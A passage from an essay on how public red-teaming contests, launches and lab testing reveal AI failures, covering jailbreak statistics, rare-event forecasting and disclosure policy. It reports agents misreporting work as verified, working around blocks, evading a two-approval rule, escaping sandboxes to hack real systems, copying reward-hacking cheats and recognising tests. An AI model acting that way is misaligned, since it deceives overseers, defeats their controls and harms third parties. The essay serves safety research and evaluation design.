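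The most reusable attacks came from even fewer people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios and on several models. Each of the four families that worked in the most scenarios came from a single person, including the largest, with 63 attacks. Nine people contributed to the fifth. If a random half of the participants had not taken part, the person behind the largest family would have had a 50% chance of being absent, although someone else might have had the same idea.

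A developer that reports 464 testers is counting many people who hardly took part. The number of attempts is no better as a measure of effort, because one person can produce hundreds by changing a few words. Hours are more informative, but how much an hour achieves depends on who is working and how. UK AISI's testers got further against similar safeguards in about two days than the participants in Anthropic's public bounty did in roughly 1,000 hours.

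Organisers could report how many people spent at least 20 hours on the same target, how many different approaches they tried, and when someone last tried a new one. Finding no failures after 30 people have each worked for a week is much stronger evidence than finding none after 3,000 people have each tried for ten minutes.

### How many kinds of attack are left?

If a contest does find failures, a developer will want to know whether it has found most kinds of failure. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate this while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Biologists face the same problem when deciding whether another season of trapping butterflies would turn up new species.

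Suppose contestants have produced N successful attacks, and N₁ of the attacks are of a kind that has appeared exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

N₁ / N

To see why, suppose we remove one of the N successes at random. Its kind is missing from the remaining successes only if it had appeared exactly once, which happens with probability N₁/N. The probability that the next success is of a kind missing from the N we have already seen is almost the same.

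Suppose two contests each produce 200 successful attacks, which experts sort into kinds. In the first, eight kinds appear only once, so the chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 8/200, or 4 per cent. In the second, 60 kinds appear only once, so the chance is about 30 per cent. Both contests could have the same attack success rate, but the developer in the second has much more left to discover.

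The estimate assumes that the next success will come from the same sort of people attacking the same system for the same rewards, and that successes are independent of one another. It also depends on how finely the experts divide attacks into kinds. If they treat every change of wording as a new kind, almost every kind will appear only once.

Repetition causes the opposite problem. If one contestant in the first invented contest submits 200 more variations of an attack that was already common, the estimate falls from 4 to 2 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. Counting each kind of attack once per person avoids this.

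The five families in Gray Swan's contest show that a developer could reach opposite conclusions from the same attacks by counting them differently. The families contained 117 attacks, and none had only one, so the estimate is zero. If we count each family once per person, there are 13 cases, and four of them are the only case in their family, so the estimate is 31 per cent. Neither figure is a fair estimate for the whole contest, because the researchers had picked out families that worked in several scenarios.

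The Good-Turing estimate is least useful when the public finds almost nothing. With no successes, it is zero divided by zero. Anthropic's public bounty before the launch of Fable 5 produced two jailbreaks. If they worked in different ways, the estimate is 2/2, or 100 per cent. A sample of two is far too small to take that number literally, but it suggests that any further jailbreak could easily work in a new way.

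### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that finds no failures is more informative if testers also measure how close each attempt came to succeeding. A model's answers vary, so a jailbreak that fails once may succeed on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities, the chances that particular queries produce the bad behaviour, to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

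Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In a set of 1,000 queries, Q(1,000) is roughly the elicitation probability of the most dangerous query. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n, so a plot of log(−log Q(n)) against log n is close to a straight line. They fit a line to the ten most dangerous queries in a test and extend it to larger n.

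Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries causes a failure one time in a million, and the most dangerous of 1,000 causes one one time in a thousand. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −6.9, so −log Q has halved while n has grown tenfold. If this pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will cause a failure about 3 per cent of the time, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 18 per cent. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

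Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, and tested the method on them. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

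A developer should worry most about forecasts that are too low. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the queries' scores instead of only the extreme ones, did so 72 per cent of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of useful information. The average error was a factor of only about 1.5. They also tried the method on failures that need no attacker, by giving a model different system prompts and asking it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by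 14 points where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

The overall risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them will.

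The method assumes that future queries will come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers will not adapt to the model's replies. Adaptation matters a great deal with well-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that the software revised in response to the model's answers. A forecast based on fixed queries would miss much of the risk from such attacks. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but a popular model may receive millions of times as many queries as its developer tested.

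Contest organisers could still use the idea. Gray Swan ran each attempt only once, so some of the failed attempts were probably near misses. Running a sample of them 100 times each would show which ones almost work. This would help most with the strongest models, because few attacks succeed against them. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but other methods may need less. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates very small probabilities by searching through a model's internal activations, and suggests using the results in forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. For a closed model, the developer would have to do this itself or give outside testers access to the activations.

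### How long does an expert need?

Testers can measure how much work it takes to produce a failure instead of counting failures. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. An expert needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier one and more than seven hours in the later one. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

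The two times measure different kinds of work. In the ten-minute case, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. In the seven-hour case, the expert had to invent a new attack. If someone had published that attack, the next person might have needed only minutes to use it, as long as the developer hadn't yet fixed the weakness. The seven hours therefore estimates how long the first attacker needs. The estimate also comes from skilled specialists, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

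The time also depends on the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) compared about five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. For the latest models from different companies, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. Davies also said that a model can look robust in its developer's published tests, and then people on Twitter quickly get it to write something toxic. Both results can be correct because companies protect some subjects much better than others, so good test results on biological weapons are no reason to expect good results on fraud.

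In June 2026, UK AISI's testers worked on Fable 5 for two days and still could not reliably complete long cyberattacks. This suggests that its safeguards were stronger than those of the 2025 systems. But the subject was different and the task was more demanding, so we can't directly compare the two days with seven hours.

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured effort in money by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get each of four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports finding no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. The highest of the four estimates was more than 100 times the lowest.

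Money is a better measure than hours if attackers can automate the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does the searching, the hours an expert needs matter less than the price of computing and the number of attempts the developer allows before closing an account.

Developers more often publish the share of attacks that a model refuses. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence of improvement on those tests, but an attacker can concentrate on requests like the other 8.5 per cent. Results also depend heavily on what is measured. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 41 per cent of OpenAI's tests but was one of the two models that held up best for FAR.AI, probably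 because OpenAI measured the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI attacked the model with its other safeguards in place.

### What a clean public test justifies

A long record without reported failures justifies a claim about an agent's average failure rate in ordinary use, as long as the version stays the same, future users resemble past ones, and somebody would have noticed the failures. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

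For deliberate attack, a clean test should change our minds only as much as it would have been likely to find an exploit. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent sure that an exploit exists, which is reasonable given that UK AISI had broken every system in its 2025 report. Suppose also that a contest would find an existing exploit 60 per cent of the time. If the contest finds nothing, the chance that there is an exploit becomes

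(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05) ≈ 88 per cent

The developer has learned only a little. If the contest would have found an existing exploit 99 per cent of the time, the same clean result would bring the chance that one exists down to 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the hard one to know is the contest's chance of finding an existing exploit, here 60 or 99 per cent. For KataGo, that chance must have been low, since three years of public play had not revealed how to beat it.

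Developers can roughly estimate how likely contestants are to find a weakness by also giving them a system with a known one, without telling them which system it is. If nobody finds the known weakness, a clean result for the new system means little. If several people find it within a day, the clean result is more convincing, although the new system's weaknesses may be harder to find. Gray Swan's contest had a rough version of this check, because the same contestants who struggled with Opus 4.5 were beating other models listed under false names.

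A test that finds no failures can also support a claim about how much an attack would cost. For example, FAR.AI reported that it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 that cost less than $14,000. Whether that is enough to deter attackers depends on what they stand to gain. An attacker who spent $14,000 to steal $500 from one person's account would lose money. But if the same attack worked on the agents of 1,000 people before the developer noticed, it would cost only $14 per account.

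## Which failures can the public not find?

A public test that turns up no failures means little if participants could not have found them. A failure may affect someone who never notices it, or produce a wrong answer that only an expert would recognize as wrong. Other failures happen only where the public has no access, such as in a laboratory that runs a model without its safeguards.

### Influence that nobody notices

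A chatbot could slowly push people towards a political view while each person saw only reasonable answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with a chatbot built to do so.

Researchers recruited registered voters in three US states and paid them to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

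Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden arguments were weak partly because they were rare. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. But rarity doesn't fully explain the weakness, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the hidden arguments received more than twice as many of them as people with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded. A remark about basic income in a chat about household budgets is also much less persuasive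 than a conversation devoted to the subject.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the modified chatbot about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them than people with the unmodified version did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it, but they used it about as much. Hardly anyone would report a fault over such a small difference, and the researchers could detect it only because they had a comparison group.

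The small effect makes this kind of manipulation less worrying. To get a larger effect, a company would have to make its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, which users would be more likely to notice. For example, it was easy to notice when xAI's Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball in May 2025. Velez and colleagues expect even less effect on issues where people already have firm views. But a shift of one point could still decide a close election. The effect could also be larger outside the study, which changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, and the participants may have been on guard because they knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.

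Outsiders can check for this without relying on users' suspicions, by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and seeing whether its answers have become more political. They would need to include questions about jobs and money, since the chatbot in the experiment didn't mention basic income when answering other questions. Outsiders should do this themselves, because the developer may be the one doing the persuading.

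The result also doesn't apply to every failure that users can't see. Persuasion takes many conversations to have much effect, but if an attacker tells an agent to steal a file and hide the theft, the agent has to succeed only once.

### Work that users can't judge

People could tell that KataGo had lost a game even if they didn't understand its moves, because the rules of Go determine the winner. No similar rules determine whether a plan for a laboratory experiment is good, so users have to judge it themselves, and they may not know enough to do that.

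Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had pairs of biologists spend two days on a plant disease problem with help from Mythos 5, the version without the extra safeguards. Pairs of general biologists did better overall than pairs of plant disease specialists. Expert graders estimated that the pairs had done 40 to 95 working days' work.

People can use a strong model to do good work outside their own field, but Anthropic still needed experts to grade that work. Across its biology tests, participants needed their expertise to tell the model's promising new ideas from speculation. The model also went ahead with plans after finding flaws in them, and reviewers repeatedly made it correct overly optimistic designs and timelines. A member of the public might simply have been impressed by the same plans. However, the tests measured the quality of the work, not how badly non-experts would have graded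 it.

If most people would miss a plausible mistake, a larger crowd can't find it by majority vote. Suppose each person has a 40 per cent chance of spotting the mistake. A majority of 1,000 people will almost certainly accept the answer. About 400 people will object, which is useful, but the developer needs an expert to tell whether they are right.

Non-experts can sometimes check the result instead of the reasoning. An Anthropic employee testing a nearly final version of a Claude model asked it to rebuild a revenue report. Claude described the work as "verified end-to-end" without having run it. The employee immediately got an error when running it, as anyone would have.

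Another employee asked Claude to watch a software release for problems. Claude reported no errors, but it had searched for only one kind, while about 77,000 errors of another kind built up. In the review that followed, the employee's doubts exposed a real mistake three times. Someone who didn't know the system would have had less reason to doubt anything. A developer could estimate how many such mistakes its customers miss by paying experts to recheck a random sample of the answers customers accepted.

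### Failures inside the laboratory

Both cases come from a sample of 886 everyday uses by Anthropic's staff before the launch. Anthropic used Claude to find mistakes in the records and group them, so the counts are rough. In 41 uses (4.6 per cent), the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 9, it worked around a block instead of stopping, and in 4, it ignored an explicit instruction or a required step.

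Any user might encounter a guess that the model hasn't checked, but some of these failures depend on rules that most people don't have. In one case, a change to Anthropic's software needed approval from two people because an AI agent had written it. Following a note it had saved for itself, Claude tried to list a human as the author so that one approval would be enough. A permission check stopped it. Someone using the model at home wouldn't see this failure because they have no two-approval rule. Companies that buy the product do have such rules, so a launch may eventually expose the same behaviour, but by then the agent is working on their systems.

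A launch also can't show what a model would do without its safeguards. UK AISI measures hacking ability with simulated company networks. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, is more complex and has stronger security than the network that a model first beat in April 2026, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised Zero Energy, but UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had done so in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off.

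GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. If its true success rate were below 78 per cent, 12 successes in 12 runs would happen less than one time in 20. Its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

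No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, so the test doesn't show that the models could break into a well-defended company. But it did reveal an ability that would probably have stayed hidden after a launch, because a customer who asks for such an attack has to get past the safeguards first, and one who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet. Members of the public can run this kind of test only on open-weight models, which have been worse at hacking than the best closed ones.

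Laboratories find some failures by accident. In 2026, Anthropic discovered four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers download from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

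UK AISI had a similar accident. It reported that it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models over 122 runs. In ten of the runs, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* attributes most of these actions to Mythos 5 and some to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The public would probably not have found this behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, and found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But Anthropic's audits before release had also missed the behaviour. The company had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and mixed signs of a real network with signs of a simulated one. It later searched about 481 million records, found no other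 incident as severe, and added tests for this behaviour to its checks before release.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

Someone who uses one agent can't see how it would behave in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty and would reject correct code. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

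When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, they could read a record of one another's earlier work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat.

Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test, so catching cheats may not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

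Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round afterwards to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2 per cent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12 per cent cheated after three rounds.

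The results may not apply to all models or all kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems. In the networks, no agent cheated on the next problem.

Testing each agent alone would have missed most of this, as would a contest in which each person attacks a single agent. A company that runs a team of agents may see them cheat, but it would struggle to tell whether they copied each other or each found the trick independently. Vaid could tell because the experiments changed only what the agents saw. Vaid works at Harvard Business School and used models that had already been released, so outsiders can find such failures after a launch, but they need a planned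 experiment more than a large number of participants.

### Models that recognize a test

An agent may also behave well because it recognizes a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 came across a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, which was due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. Anthropic reports that the model's reasoning described this as a "classic agentic safety test" and discussed what the correct behaviour for the test would be.

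In 2025, some models were already reasoning about whether they were being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs that checked for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. It also cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of cases early in training and 80 per cent later.

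Li and colleagues then asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 records. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real record, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. These scores are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested.

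More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated ordinary programming work so well that three Claude models could hardly distinguish it from real sessions by UK AISI's staff. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But in the same simulated setting, the models could still recognize tests of whether they would sabotage safety research, because the task itself showed that it was a test.

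It is less clear how much this changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of dangerous tasks when it suspected a test and 39 per cent when it didn't. Suspicion may have made the model more careful, or obvious danger in a task may have caused both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a test and should perhaps refuse, then followed the instruction anyway.

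*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding remarks about being tested to models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the models' answers. But models don't always mention that they suspect a test. When Mythos 5 refused one request for malware, it wrote nothing about a test, yet Anthropic's tools for interpreting its internal activations suggested that it had recognized one.

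A public contest may be no harder for a model to recognize as a test than a laboratory test is, because contestants attack agents in invented companies with invented records. After a launch, however, nearly all the conversations are real. If a model mistakes 10 per cent of real conversations for tests, it will still treat the other 90 per cent as real, and if it behaves badly in those, millions of people may see it. This is a good reason to check laboratory results against what happens after a launch.

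The public is least likely to find failures in rare, high-stakes situations. Few people will ever ask an agent to handle a possibly lethal prescription, and an agent that receives a real request of this kind may mistake it for a test. Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still be representative if the model would be just as likely to take the real situation for a test.

But a model that mistakes reality for a test may also behave worse. During its hacking incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and carried on. Anthropic at first took this at face value, but later concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, because clearer signs of reality hardly changed its actions until they were unambiguous. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent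 of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test doesn't show how they would behave on the real internet.

### Who is missing from the crowd

Even when ordinary people could recognize a failure, the right people have to take part. Gray Swan's community has about 15,000 members, counting everyone in its Discord channel, but only 464 people took part in its contest with 13 models. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that the pool of people able and willing to attack leading models has shrunk because agents take more technical skill to attack than chatbots did. He added that the community would also be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep its members interested.

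The person best at tricking models on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. As contests become more technical, they may lose people like this, whose different ways of thinking are the main reason to use a crowd. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks a student with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. This should bring in more people, but if they all learn the same methods, they may also find the same weaknesses.

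A contest that pays people to steal data will reveal little about whether an agent gives bad medical advice. People who want to use an exploit themselves may search harder than any contestant, but they won't report what they find.

A crowd can also leave out whole languages and countries. Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and its safeguards may vary too. If one user in 1,000 writes in a particular language, a random sample of 464 users has only a 37 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A launch reaches these users, but their complaints help only if someone at the company can read them. Country matters too, because a remark that seems harmless in one place may be dangerous or illegal in another.

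The table gives a rough judgement of how well each approach would catch these failures, with skilled attacks and everyday faults included for comparison.

| Failure | Internal testing | Contest | Launch | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Good, if the developer wants to find it | Poor | Likeliest, if outsiders audit the answers | Fair, but a company's hidden instructions stay hidden |
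| Mistakes that only experts recognize | Likeliest, with paid experts | Poor, unless experts judge the results | Fair, among expert customers | Fair, if experts study the model |
| Dangerous abilities behind safeguards | Likeliest, with the safeguards off | Poor | Poor | Good, but only after release |
| Evading workplace rules | Likeliest, through staff use | Fair, if the scenario includes such rules | Good, among business customers | Fair |
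| Cheating that spreads among agents | Likeliest, if the developer tests teams | Poor | Fair, but the cause is hard to identify | Good, through planned experiments |
| Behaving differently in tests | Fair, with realistic tests or replayed conversations | Poor | Likeliest, if someone monitors real use | Good for studying the cause |
| Failures in neglected languages | Poor, unless testers speak them | Poor, unless speakers take part | Likeliest | Good, if local researchers test the model |
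| Exploits that take skill to find | Good, with AI attackers and experts | Likeliest for closed models | Fair, but attackers may not report them | Likeliest for open models |
| Visible faults in everyday use | Fair | Poor | Likeliest | Fair |

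## What harm can public testing do, and how can it be reduced?

A public launch is good at exposing everyday faults, but users suffer from those faults before the developer learns of them. A rough calculation shows how quickly the harm can add up. Suppose ten million people use an agent five times a day, one use in 100,000 ends in a harmful failure, and the developer takes four days to fix the fault. These numbers are only illustrative. The number of harmful episodes is

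10,000,000 × 5 × 1/100,000 × 4 = 2,000

Developers can limit the harm by releasing the agent to fewer people and capping how much each person can use it per day, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Safety classifiers and testing before launch make failures less frequent. Monitoring, easy reporting and a quick way to restore the old version shorten the time a failure lasts. A sandbox lets the agent fail without causing harm outside it.

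A smaller release reduces harm by less than the sum suggests, because the developer takes longer to notice the fault. With 100,000 users instead of ten million, the sum gives 20 failures. But if one failure in 100 leads to a report, about 100 will happen on average before the first report, whatever the size of the release. Ten million users produce 100 failures in about five hours, while 100,000 users take about 20 days. The smaller release reduces the number of failures only after that, during the repair. If the repair takes just under four more days, the ten million users suffer about 1,900 further failures and the 100,000 users about 19, for totals of about 2,000 and 120. To reduce the first 100, the developer needs better monitoring. If it notices one failure in ten, only about 10 will happen on average before it finds the fault.

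The sum is a poor guide when a single failure could be catastrophic. Suppose the same agent also causes a disaster, such as shutting down a hospital's computers, once in ten billion uses. People use it 200 million times in four days, so the expected number of disasters in that time is 0.02. That is tiny compared with 2,000, but it means a 2 per cent chance of a disaster within four days and 84 per cent within a year. A quick fix doesn't help if the disaster is the first sign of the fault. Testing can't rule it out either, because by the 3/n rule the developer would need 30 billion uses without a disaster to support a bound of one in ten billion. The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do.

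### Users who never agreed to be testers

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more US states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

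These are allegations, and they concern a finished product, not an experiment. But they suggest a problem for any developer that releases systems partly to learn how they fail. If it tells people a product is safe, it can hardly argue later that they accepted the risks of a test.

People can only consent to a test if they know they are in one. A developer can ask for volunteers, tell them what the agent may get wrong, give them a simple way to report problems, and let them return to the older version. Accepting terms of service at sign-up provides none of this. Children can't give this kind of consent, so the developer should exclude them from early versions.

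Users' consent also does not cover other people affected by the agent. The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's home for a keyboard had not agreed to test Meta's Muse. To protect such people, a developer has to restrict what an early agent can do to them, for example by requiring the owner's approval before it gives out an address or makes an appointment.

Choosing informed adult volunteers makes a limited rollout safer but less informative. Volunteers who know that a chatbot may flatter them are less likely to be harmed by flattery, and so less likely to reveal the harm it could do to someone in a crisis. Experts can play the part of a vulnerable user, as someone did when testing GPT-4o by pretending to have an eating disorder. This is a better first step than waiting for a real case.

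A sandboxed contest avoids most of these problems as long as the agents stay inside the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the models then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to conduct a review, in which it found break-ins by its own models. An organiser should therefore assume that a capable agent may escape, and keep real passwords and customer records away from the machines it runs on.

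### Publishing a working attack

If a tester posts a working jailbreak on social media, criminals can read it as easily as the developer can. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can get help with weapons and plan attacks.

Software companies and security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades through coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to repair it, often a few months, and the researcher may then publish. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports to the affected companies since 1988 and helped settle when to publish. The delay gives users time to install a repair, and the deadline prevents the company from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely.

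AI developers have adopted only parts of this system. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite way to report jailbreaks. Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply to join. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

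Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, and it relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The history of KataGo is a reason for some caution, since a defence can learn the examples and still miss a close variation. But they are clearly right that the buttons are inadequate, because someone who has found a general method needs to explain it to a specialist and can't do that with a thumbs-down on a single answer.

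Confidentiality agreements can also stop a researcher from warning other companies. In Gray Swan's contest, attacks that worked against the strongest model often worked against all the other models too. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the rules of the two bounties don't make clear whether a participant may tell another developer that its model has the same weakness.

Anthropic's programme for reporting jailbreaks that enable hacking in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to the pressure on Anthropic after the government suspended Fable 5, and point out that jailbreaks for biological weapons are no less serious.

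They want confidentiality agreements to cover only the exact prompts and the harmful answers. A researcher could then describe a finding in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a deadline had passed, and could tell governments and other affected developers earlier. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would grade each report, notify every affected developer at once, and publish how long repairs took. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and so has a professional interest in outside testing. Even with those contacts, Gleave reports that developers dispute how serious findings are and don't guarantee they will act.

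An embargo does less good when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Protecting people who report flaws

Researchers who look for dangerous answers usually have to break the developer's terms of use. The developer could close their accounts or threaten to sue, even if the researchers intended to report everything they found.

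*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) makes three proposals for reporting flaws of all kinds, not only jailbreaks. The first is a standard report form and agreed rules of conduct, so that developers can reproduce a problem and see that the researcher acted responsibly. The second is for developers to accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules (a legal safe harbour). The third is shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because many flaws carry over from one company's system to another's.

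A criminal might claim to be a researcher after being caught. Rules of conduct are a reasonable answer, and could require testers to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, stay out of other people's data, and report promptly. Someone who sold an attack or used it on a stranger's account would then have no protection. A company's promise of protection also doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies.

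In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome it as a first step towards a clearing house, but developers still have to respond to the reports.

Developers may have a legal reason to ignore reports of failures. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove the company was negligent. If an independent body also keeps a dated copy of each report, the company gains much less by ignoring it.

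### What bounties paid in 2026

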